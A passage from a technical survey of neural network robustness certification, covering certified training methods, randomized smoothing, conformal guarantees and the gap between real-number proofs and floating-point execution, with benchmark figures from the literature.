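In the running example, the original network has a worst-case loss of 0.47, at a margin of 0.5. An attack that gets stuck at x = 0 gives a loss of 0.20, and interval bounds give a verified loss of 0.97. As w falls from 1 to 0, the verified loss falls but the other two don't change, so training on either of them would not lead to the certifiable network.

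### From linear relaxations to intervals

Wong and Kolter built their verified loss from the triangle relaxation of each ReLU. Solving a linear program for every training image would take too long, so they used its dual, a second linear program in which every permitted solution gives a valid bound. They computed one such solution with a formula applied backwards through the network. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, note that the computation this method requires grows with the square of the number of hidden units, and that a later version using random projections reduced this to linear growth.

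In 2018 two groups, led by Matthew Mirman at ETH Zurich and Sven Gowal at DeepMind, replaced the linear relaxation with plain intervals, a method called interval bound propagation (IBP).

Training with IBP takes little computation because each layer needs only two matrix multiplications, but the intervals can widen very fast. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) measured growth factors between 10 and 100 for most linear layers, and these factors multiply from layer to layer. Training on the full radius from the start would mean minimizing bounds so large that they are nearly meaningless. IBP training therefore starts with a radius of zero and gradually raises it, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the verified one. Gowal's group needed hundreds of passes through the training data for this schedule. Shi and colleagues later shortened it with a special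 choice of starting weights, a penalty that controls which ReLUs are active, and a standard rescaling of each layer's values.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, a compromise that uses intervals to bound the hidden layers and the tighter CROWN relaxation only for the final scores. The computation therefore grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically. Training begins with these mixed bounds and ends with pure intervals.

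### Why looser bounds trained better networks

The looser bound works better for training, even though a tighter relaxation certifies more images on any ordinary network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and certified each result with the relaxation used to train it. At a radius of 0.3, intervals certified 86.8 percent of the test images, CROWN 70.2 percent, and a relaxation equivalent to Wong and Kolter's 69.8 percent.

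Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, and the optimizer always finds the best weights, then training with the tighter one never certifies less. Yet training with hBox, a relaxation strictly tighter than intervals, certified only 83.7 percent, less than training with intervals. The optimizer must therefore have failed to find the best weights, and they identify two reasons for this failure.

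One difficulty in certified training is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single neuron whose output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the lower line for a ReLU by comparing the two ends of its input range. When w is between −1 and 0, they choose the constant 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1. When w is just above 0, they switch to the sloping line, and the bound drops to w. The true minimum is 1 on both sides of the switch, and interval bounds give exactly this value. Training relies on the gradient, which at w = 0.1 does not reflect the better bound on the other side of zero.

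The other reason is that tight bounds depend on the weights in a complicated way. If the first layer's weights shift by an amount δ in a fixed direction, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN's upper line has slope u/(u − l), where the bounds u and l both depend on the weights. Each layer therefore adds fractions containing δ, and the degree of the resulting polynomials can grow exponentially with depth, which makes it easy for gradient descent to get stuck.

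Jovanović and colleagues found that intervals did best in five of six combinations of dataset and network, and were 0.7 points behind a version of CROWN-IBP in the sixth. They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but removing one defect usually made another worse, and none of the repaired versions beat intervals.

Comparing the five relaxations is a fairly weak test of this explanation because they differ in several ways at once. Balauca and colleagues ran a better test by changing only the optimization. They replaced the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over small random shifts of those weights, which removes jumps in the loss and flattens poor local optima. With this smoothing, the certified accuracy from DeepPoly training rose from 90.0 to 91.9 percent, while that from interval training (IBP) fell from 91.2 to 90.5. DeepPoly, the tighter relaxation, therefore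 did better, as the theorem would suggest. However, Kaulen and colleagues still describe methods based on IBP as giving the best results.

### Unsound training and sound certificates

IBP alone restricts a network more than robustness requires. Müller and colleagues proposed a remedy called SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), which handles each training image in three steps:

1. A PGD attack looks for an input in the ball with a high loss.
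2. The program places a small box of radius λε around that input, with λ between 0 and 1, and shifts the box if necessary so that it lies inside the ball.
3. It propagates intervals through the small box and uses the resulting bound in the loss.

With λ = 0.1 in the original running example, if the attack finds x = 1, the box runs from 0.8 to 1. The second ReLU is zero there, and the lower bound on the margin is 0.5, the true minimum. Intervals over the whole ball gave −0.5. But if the attack gets stuck at 0, the box runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and the lower bound is 1.3, although the margin falls to 0.5 elsewhere in the ball. SABR's training bound is therefore not sound for the whole ball, as Müller and colleagues say.

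Certificates for networks trained with SABR are sound even though its training loss is not, because the loss does not issue them. After training, Müller and colleagues give the network to MN-BaB, a complete branch-and-bound verifier, which examines each test image over the full ball. Its proofs depend only on the final weights and its own bounds, not on how the weights were trained. A poor training loss can therefore limit how much MN-BaB proves, but it cannot produce a false proof. Formal methods researchers accept a similar division of labour when an untrusted program searches for a proof and a trusted one checks it.

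Even a sound training loss would not certify the test images, because it bounds the loss on training images, at weights that the next training step will change. Every new image needs its own proof under either method. It would be a mistake to report the small-box bound as certified accuracy.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues then found that a simpler mixture works about as well. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, compute both the verified loss from intervals and the adversarial loss from an attack, and add them in fixed proportions. They call the method MTL-IBP, where MTL stands for multi-task learning:

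L_MTL-IBP = α · L_verified + (1 − α) · L_adversarial

Setting α = 1 gives IBP training, and setting α = 0 gives adversarial training. In the running example with the stuck attack, the true worst-case loss is 0.47. The combined loss is 0.59 at α = 0.5 but only 0.28 at α = 0.1, so it is not a sound upper bound in general either.

Choosing α to bring the mixture as close as possible to the worst-case loss often does not produce the network with the best balance of ordinary and worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They estimated the worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each score difference. At a radius of 2/255, a training loss that overestimated the worst-case loss worked better, while at 8/255 an underestimate did. The best α was between 0.001 and 0.01 at the smaller radius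 and about 0.5 at the larger one. A training loss can therefore help find good weights without accurately estimating the worst-case loss.

These methods also change which verifier is used for certification. Müller and colleagues trained networks with a range of values of λ and checked each with intervals, DeepPoly and MN-BaB. At λ = 1, which is plain IBP, the three verifiers gave nearly the same result. As λ fell, the share of inputs that intervals could certify dropped quickly, even though the training used intervals. The share that MN-BaB could certify rose at first, because the networks had become more accurate, and fell only when the boxes were too small to keep the networks verifiable. SABR and MTL-IBP therefore depend on the complete verifiers developed in work on branch and bound. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a shared benchmark for certified training methods, describes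 the unsound losses as more effective than the sound ones.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer architecture with each method. On unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, the networks gave the correct class this often:

| Training method | Trained for radius 2/255 | Trained for radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (no radius) | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7% | 78.7% |
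| IBP | 67.5% | 48.5% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 54.3% |

Adversarial training makes a network resist attacks without making its robustness provable, so comparing it with standard and certified training roughly separates the accuracy lost to robustness from the accuracy lost to certifiability. At the smaller radius, adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 3 points. IBP lowers it by another 21 points and MTL-IBP by another 10. At the larger radius, adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 13 points, and MTL-IBP lowers it by another 24. Most of the loss therefore comes from making robustness provable. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, MTL-IBP's accuracy is only 0.3 points below that of standard training.

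Certifiable networks give up some flexibility, as the states of their ReLUs show. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues found that interval bounds left 65.5 percent of the ReLUs undecided in an adversarially trained network, compared with 3.7 percent in a SABR network and 1.2 percent in an IBP network. A network with so few undecided ReLUs is almost linear within each ball, so a verifier that uses little computation can handle it easily, but this also limits how sharply the scores can vary around an image.

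IBP training makes interval bounds tighter than certification requires. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures tightness on a scale where 1 means that interval bounds are exact. Training raised tightness to as much as 0.98 as the perturbation radius grew, but a SABR network with a tightness of only 0.18 was certifiably robust on 57.7 percent of images at radius 2/255. Some of the accuracy lost with plain IBP was therefore avoidable, and SABR and MTL-IBP have recovered part of it.

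Whether all of it is avoidable remains open. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved limits that hold for any training method. They consider points spaced 2 apart on a line, with the two classes alternating. With nine such points, no network with one hidden layer can classify them all and be provably robust at radius 0.5 by interval bounds, although robust networks exist at that radius. For deeper networks, three points are enough to make such a proof impossible, but only if it must cover regions reaching right up to the border between classes. Image classifiers are deep, and their certificates need not reach the border, so these theorems do not rule out better methods on CIFAR-10. Tighter relaxations also have limits. Baader and colleagues show that even the triangle relaxation cannot be exact for a function as simple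 as the larger of two inputs, whatever network computes it.

### Given networks and chosen networks

Critics of certified training object that certifying a network built to be certifiable gives no information about the networks people use, and that such a network performs worse at its ordinary task. Defenders reply that designers may choose which network to use, and that attempts to prove robustness after ordinary training mostly fail anyway. Each side relies on several claims, some better supported than others.

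By definition, a certificate covers only one network. The conclusion that it gives no information about networks in use also requires the assumption that people do not use certifiably trained networks. This is plausible given the accuracy figures above, but the papers on certified training test research networks on standard image collections and do not survey deployed systems.

There is much better evidence for the claim that certified training lowers ordinary accuracy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reports that the best accuracy from certified training on CIFAR-10 is typically half that of standard training. Mao and colleagues found the same kind of loss under controlled conditions, but its size depended heavily on the task, and on MNIST it almost disappeared.

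A certified score partly measures how well the training suits the verifier. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) describes a test in which one group's certification method proved less than 10 percent robustness on a network trained for Wong and Kolter's bound. The reverse pairing did just as badly. The survey *SoK* (2020) reports the same pattern more widely. Maleki and Adibi studied an MNIST network trained with a semidefinite bound, which could be robust on at most 48 percent of inputs. A semidefinite verifier different from the one used in training certified 22 percent, and running a fast linear verifier first raised the total to 36 percent. A mismatched verifier therefore undercounts the robust inputs, but its proofs for the inputs it does certify are still valid.

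Raghunathan and colleagues compare the designer's freedom to that of a programmer. Verifying arbitrary networks is hard, but people can train networks to be verifiable, just as they can write verifiable programs. No experiment can settle in general whether to rely on this freedom, because the answer depends on who controls the training. A regulator or customer who receives finished weights doesn't have it. One group may also design a network that another must take as given. Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification competition lists a benchmark named "challenging_certified_training_2026", in which networks produced by certified training apparently serve as fixed problems for verifiers.

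Robustness proofs fail on networks from standard training for two reasons. First, attacks against these networks almost always succeed, as *SoK* notes, so for most images there is no robustness to prove, and even a perfect verifier would report a violation. Second, even among the images that resist attack, only a small share can be verified, according to Mirman and colleagues.

Adversarially trained networks are the better test because they withstand attacks. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues' PGD network withstood strong attacks on 99 percent of the images, but MN-BaB, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten. Ten failures on their own are weak evidence, since MN-BaB would fail on all ten about one time in nine even if it could certify 20 percent of images. But the result was the same for all ten adversarially trained networks in the benchmark, across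 three datasets, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

Whether a network needs special training to be certified depends partly on its size. Katz and colleagues proved properties of ACAS Xu networks that had not been trained for certification, but these had only 300 ReLUs and five inputs. The evidence therefore shows a need for special training only for image classifiers of the size used in certified training research, and only with current verifiers. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification* takes a middle course. It uses ordinary adversarial training but adds a term to the loss that discourages undecided ReLUs, so that an exact verifier has fewer cases to check.

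For a designer who can choose, the main alternative to a certified network is an adversarially trained one without certificates. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues' PGD network classifies 78.7 percent of ordinary images correctly and withstands their attacks on 35.9 percent. Their MTL-IBP network classifies 54.3 percent correctly and is provably robust on 35.4 percent. The designer would therefore give up 24 points of ordinary accuracy to get proof that no attack of that size can succeed, on about the same share of images as the PGD network defends against the attacks tried. At 2/255, the certified network's ordinary accuracy is 10 points lower than the PGD network's, and it is provably robust on 64.4 percent of images, 8 points below the share on which the PGD network withstands attack. That trade could be reasonable where a single deliberate error is disastrous, but a poor one for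 sorting holiday photographs.

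## Statistical certificates from randomized smoothing

Unlike certified training, randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It certifies the robustness of a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. The method works for networks of almost any size, but its certificates depend on random sampling.

Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the method as PixelDP and used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest guarantee possible for Gaussian noise.

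### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Smoothing starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a new classifier g from it:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + noise) = c)

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an input x, with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that the base classifier f is most likely to return for the noisy input.

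Suppose the winning class has a share of at least p of the votes at x, with p above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same class at every input closer to x than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Distance here means L2 (straight-line) distance. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

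The proof is based on the worst base classifier f that would give the observed share of votes. An attack moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, implies that the winning class loses votes fastest if f divides the input space along a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack. If the class has a share p at x, that boundary lies at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. The vote is tied when the centre reaches the boundary, and the original class wins if the attack moves the centre any less than that.

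This is the two-class version of the theorem. The general version also uses an upper bound q on the share of the runner-up:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Setting q = 1 − p gives the first formula again.

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, regardless of architecture. It is also tight, because for every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares would make g change its class. For a particular f, however, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true robust radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a case where g returns one class everywhere but the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero. The method is therefore incomplete, however many samples are used.

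In the running example, the network returns class A when |x| is below 1.5. With σ = 0.5, class A gets 99.7 percent of the votes at x = 0. The certified radius is 1.39, while the true radius of the smoothed classifier is almost exactly 1.5.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares for a neural network of realistic size, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them with a procedure called CERTIFY:

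1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the class's true share. The bound is too high with a probability of at most α, set to 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because a class that won partly by luck would look too popular in the sample that selected it.

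To get a lower bound of 0.9, the class needs about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes. With only 100 copies it would need 99. Even a unanimous vote has a limited value, since the lower bound is then α^(1/n) for n copies. With 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. For σ = 0.5 the cap is 1.9. (A summary table in the paper credits σ = 0.5 with certificates at radius 2, which must be a slip. The detailed results list them under σ = 1.)

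Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Prediction alone needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds and the procedure abstained on 12 percent of images; with 10,000, it abstained on 1 percent. An attacker can exploit abstention. A perturbation inside the certified radius cannot change the class that the smoothed classifier g returns, but it can bring the vote so close to a tie that the deployed system often abstains.

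### In what sense a certificate is a proof

The theorem is exact, but a certificate combines it with an estimate that may be wrong. If the lower bound on the vote share is too high, CERTIFY may report a radius in which g is not robust. (The theorem also assumes ideal Gaussian noise, which computers only approximate.)

The failure probability is the chance that the random noise drawn by CERTIFY gives an incorrect lower bound. It does not mean that one attack in a thousand succeeds, because when the bound is correct, no perturbation within the radius can change the predicted class.

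At a failure rate of 0.001, a run over 10,000 inputs should produce at most ten false certificates on average, and nothing distinguishes them from the others. They could make up a large share of the total if few inputs pass. If CERTIFY certified only 100 inputs, ten false certificates would be a tenth of the total. Rerunning CERTIFY on an input until it succeeds raises the failure rate with each attempt.

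False certificates have little effect on certified accuracy over a test set. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Their formula, which allows for false certificates, gives a true share of at least 48 percent for those images, with 99.9 percent confidence.

A user can also lower the failure rate without losing much radius. To be 99.9 percent confident that all 10,000 certificates are true, the user can set α to one in ten million for each. In the example with 90,300 votes, this reduces the radius from 0.641 to 0.635. Keeping the cap for unanimous votes at 3.8σ would take about 2.3 times as many copies, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

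### Why many do not call it verification

The University of Pennsylvania course covers smoothing before "formal methods for verified robustness", which it treats as a separate topic. By the lecture's definition, CERTIFY is not sound if its failure rate is above zero. Some machine learning researchers also keep the terms apart. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) lists "verification" and randomized smoothing as different methods in a table of results.

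One of the bluntest objections to smoothing comes from machine learning. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), who are promoting a deterministic alternative, argue in *LipNeXt* that even a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, where guarantees "must be absolute". They also argue that lowering the rate would take many more noisy copies. This second point is weaker than it sounds, because the number of copies grows only logarithmically as the failure rate falls. A rate of one in a billion takes about three times as many copies as one in a thousand. No number of copies brings the rate to zero, so smoothing cannot be used where that is required.

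A more serious problem for formal methods is that the certificate describes g, not the original network. In the running example with σ = 3, class A gets only 38 percent of the votes at x = 0, so the smoothed classifier returns B. CERTIFY would report class B with a radius of about 0.89, although the original network returns A throughout that interval. The certificate is true of g, but to benefit from it, an engineer would have to deploy g instead and run the network many times for each decision. The theorem also covers only whether the class stays the same, so it does not apply directly to other properties, such as the limits on scores that Katz and colleagues checked for ACAS Xu.

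Smoothing certificates usually concern the L2 norm, whereas most deterministic certificates for image classifiers use L∞. The two are hard to compare for large images. A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values. Changing each by one brightness level out of 255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.5, so a certificate with an L2 radius of 0.5 does not cover this change. But an L2 radius of 1 allows one value to change from its minimum to its maximum, which an L∞ radius of 8/255 does not cover. Other noise distributions can give guarantees in other norms, but the prospects for L∞ look poor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cites a paper titled *Random smoothing might be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images*.

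The main argument for smoothing has been that it scales. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact verifiers in 2019 could handle networks of up to about 100,000 activations, and only if training had restricted those networks. No other certified defence had been shown to work on full-size ImageNet pictures, but smoothing worked on them with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier.

On the small images of CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared randomized smoothing with a deterministic method by Wong and others, using the same small architecture. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. They attribute this to the base classifier being less constrained, since it has to cope with noise but does not have to keep any bounds tight. A designer who can choose the system may reasonably accept a small, known failure rate in exchange for a more accurate classifier.

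### Smoothing on ImageNet in 2025 and 2026

A base classifier trained only on clean images usually does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues added noise during training. Many recent systems instead put a denoiser in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, as the denoiser. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier.

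*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) evaluated this method with a 552-million-parameter denoiser and a 305-million-parameter classifier. The table gives the share of ImageNet images certified at each L2 radius, using the best noise level for that radius.

| Method | Guarantee | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with ResNet-50 (Cohen and colleagues) | Statistical | 49% | 37% | 19% |
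| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser (measured by Sun and colleagues) | Statistical | 64.4% | 52.4% | 24.0% |
| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | Deterministic | – | 22.4% | – |

The last row shows that smoothing is no longer the only certified method that works on ImageNet. LipNeXt relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. If the sign of a score s(x) decides between two classes, the class cannot change within a distance of |s(x)|/K. LipNeXt's layers keep K at 1, and its largest version has two billion parameters. A certificate requires only one run of the network.

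Smoothing can be described in the same way, since Cohen and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share p has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by this constant gives the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p) again. Smoothing therefore has a known constant for any network but must estimate the score, whereas LipNeXt computes the score directly but has to restrict the architecture to control the constant.

That restriction still lowers accuracy considerably. The LipNeXt network trained for radius 1 classifies 41.0 percent of unaltered images correctly. The denoised system with σ = 0.5 classifies 74.4 percent correctly and certifies a share of images 30 percentage points larger at that radius. Smoothing also lowers accuracy somewhat, since a large pretrained classifier of the same type reaches 88.6 percent without noise, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025).

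Choosing σ also involves a compromise between small and large radii. Sun and colleagues found that σ = 0.5 certified 64.4 percent of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 2, while σ = 1 certified 47.8 and 24.0 percent at those radii. Their method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ for each input and certifies that the choice stays the same nearby. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. Either certificate could fail, so each gets half of the total failure rate of 0.001. After fine-tuning, this single system certified 60.6 percent of images at radius 0.5 and 17.0 percent at radius 2.

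Sun and colleagues also formalized their theorems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The theorems therefore meet a standard of proof that formal methods researchers would recognize, although each certificate still depends on sampling.

Certification is still slow. At 110 seconds per image, one graphics processor would need about 64 days to certify the 50,000 images of the usual ImageNet validation set, so researchers test small samples. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) keeps the failure rate of 0.001 but uses 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000, and certifies only 100 ImageNet images. With so few images, a result near 50 percent has a standard error of five percentage points, a much larger source of error than false certificates.

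Smoothing has also spread beyond images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to language models used to detect attacks in network traffic.

### Conformal methods and the verification competition

Conformal inference is another way to get a statistical guarantee without assumptions about the network. It computes a score for each example in a calibration set. If a new example is exchangeable with these, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally likely, its score is no more likely to be the largest than any other. With 999 calibration examples, the largest calibration score can therefore serve as a limit that the new score exceeds with a probability of at most one in a thousand.

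Two tools with probabilistic methods entered VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, in 2026. Both come from a team at Vanderbilt University. NNV mainly computes sets that contain every possible output, a standard formal methods approach. It also offers a method based on conformal prediction that handles large networks and inputs better, but for which "only probabilistic guarantees can be provided", as the team writes in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. Its Python successor, n2v, also offers deterministic analysis and "probabilistic verification via conformal inference".

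The meaning of such a guarantee depends on where the calibration examples come from. If they are random points in the perturbation ball, the guarantee covers another random point, not the worst one. In the running example with class A's score lowered to 0.99, counterexamples fill one percent of the interval. A conformal method could correctly report that the margin is positive with at least 95 percent probability, even though the network is not robust. This may be enough for random sensor noise, but against an attacker it is much weaker than a smoothing certificate, which covers every perturbation within its radius.

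Zargarbashi and colleagues combine the two ideas to reduce the computation that smoothing needs. They replace most of the votes with a quick test, such as checking whether the network's highest score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on calibration images with conformal risk control, which limits how often the test accepts an input whose class an attack has changed. An attacked input is not exchangeable with clean images, so they use the smoothing theorem to bound how much an attack can raise the risk. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the simplest version of their method has to keep the risk on clean images below 2.7 percent to guarantee a risk of at most 5 percent under attack.

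On ImageNet at that radius, the quick test certified 56 percent of images, using 50 runs of the network to choose the class and one more for the certificate. Ordinary smoothing certified 70 percent but needed 1,950 runs for the certificate. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the quick test's guarantee holds only on average over future inputs, and it may fail much more often for a particular class or group of images.

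The competition rules penalize wrong answers but have no separate result for a property that holds only with high probability. Unlike the conformal tools, SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, can report that a property holds without giving a failure probability. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and checks whether any of them violates the property. Its developer calls its positive answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox never gives a positive answer for problems with binary inputs and outputs, because its random search cannot prove that a property holds, but its search over continuous inputs cannot prove this either.

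## Real-number proofs and floating-point networks

The proofs described so far concern networks that compute with real numbers. Computers instead use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of each operation. Most verifiers do not account for this difference, so a proof that is correct for the real-number network can be false for the program that runs.

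### How rounding changes a result

Single precision, the default format in the main machine learning libraries, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵ it can represent only even whole numbers. A computer that adds 1 to 2²⁴ therefore has to round the sum, and the standard rule takes it back down to 2²⁴. As a result,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

is 0 in single precision. Double precision keeps 53 digits and gives the correct answer, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the computer subtracts first, as in 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1.

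A neuron may add up thousands of terms, and the usual description of a network does not specify their order, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out for ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging trained networks. Parallel processors may add the terms in varying orders. Software may also choose between several algorithms for the same layer, or merge two layers to save time. One file of weights can therefore produce many slightly different programs.

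Rounding can break even properties that look obvious. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid, always rises as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its single-precision version can fall as x rises. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

### Three meanings of soundness

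Once rounding matters, a verifier can be sound in three different senses:

- It is sound for the real-valued model if its algorithm, carried out in exact arithmetic, never proves a false property.
- Its own arithmetic is sound if the program that carries out the algorithm, rounding included, never proves a false property of the real-valued model.
- It is sound for the deployed program if every property it proves also holds for the outputs that the running software computes.

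The standard way to make a verifier's own arithmetic sound is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If a verifier bounds the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ this way in double precision, both bounds are 1. This is correct for real numbers, but a program running in single precision returns 0.

A verifier that works in single precision does better. After the addition, its interval runs from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, and after the subtraction it runs from 0 to 2, which contains both answers. But if the verifier subtracts first, both bounds are 1 again, and the interval excludes 0. To cover the deployed program, a verifier must either be given the precision and the order of operations or allow for all the possibilities.

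Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output of the real-valued network, and practically sound if they contain the output of the deployed one. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants, even with careful rounding. They also tested well-known verifiers on networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments, and every verifier failed.

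The gap can also affect counterexamples. Manino and colleagues translated two sets of problems from VNN-COMP into C programs and reran the counterexamples that verifiers had found. For two of the 208 violated properties, none of the known counterexamples worked in the C version. A verifier's "violated" result may therefore be correct for the real-valued model but not for a particular program.

### Rounding inside the verifier

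MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, relies on a mixed-integer solver that computes in floating point. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed that rounding in the solver can lead to a false proof. They built a small network that violates the property being checked and tested thousands of variants with three different solvers, and MIPVerify returned "proved" every time.

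These proofs were false even for the real-valued network, so the fault lay in the verifier's arithmetic. The error was also large, since rounding hid a whole region of inputs that belonged to the other class rather than just moving a point across a nearby border between classes. Zombori and colleagues used the same weakness to hide a backdoor, a secret input pattern that makes a network misbehave, in an MNIST classifier. The altered classifier got the same verification results as the original.

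Very small changes to the weights defeat this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others exist. They also argue that a more precise solver would not be enough, because it could give correct answers about the real-valued network, but the deployed network would still round its calculations.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, studied networks that nobody had tampered with. They used standard methods to train small convolutional networks to resist attacks, then took 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images that MIPVerify had proved robust. They darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded, then searched the ball of allowed perturbations for an input that the network misclassified when run. They ran this search on five PyTorch implementations of convolutional layers.

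The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Every implementation had at least one success on each dataset. Of the successes, 66 were on CIFAR-10, and 32 involved the Winograd convolution algorithm, which saves time but produces larger rounding errors.

These results mainly concern soundness for the deployed program, because the five implementations differ and no single real-valued proof can describe them all. But the experiment does not fully isolate this problem, since MIPVerify's solver also rounds, although it uses double precision and the networks used single.

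Jia and Rinard prove that such borderline inputs exist for almost any network. If a continuous network is robust at some input of a class but does not assign that class to every input, then there are inputs whose smallest margin within the ball is positive but arbitrarily close to zero. In the running example with radius 1, the smallest margin is 0.5 in the ball around 0 and 0.1 in the ball around 0.4, and it approaches zero as the center approaches 0.5. Close enough to 0.5, the margin may be smaller than the rounding error.

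Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to this problem because they can prove robustness right up to the border. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so its loose bounds happened to protect it. Loose bounds do not always protect a verifier, since Jia and Rinard also designed networks for which CROWN gave false proofs under all five implementations.

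An engineer might add a similar safety margin by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing without a proven bound on the rounding error, which for some networks could be much larger than the margin.

### Lipschitz certificates

The Lipschitz constant in a certificate usually overestimates how fast the margin can change. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether this overestimate leaves enough room for rounding on a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which computes with exact fractions. The certifier's own arithmetic is therefore sound, but its certificates assume that the network also computes exactly.

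Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers that Tobler and colleagues had used. Using a larger Lipschitz constant cannot rule them out, because a floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding can make its outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount even when the inputs are extremely close together.

Murray's solution is to keep the constant for the real-valued network and limit the rounding errors separately. Let m̂(x) be the margin that the running network computes at x, and K the Lipschitz constant of the real-valued margin. The new condition for a certificate is

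m̂(x) − Kε − E_centre − E_ball > 0

for every competing class. E_centre limits the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_ball limits it at every point in the ball. The proof needs both because it goes from the computed margin at x to the real one, then to the real margin at another point x′, and finally to the computed margin there. If the computed margin is 2, K is 5 and ε is 0.3, for example, the two rounding terms together have to stay below 0.5.

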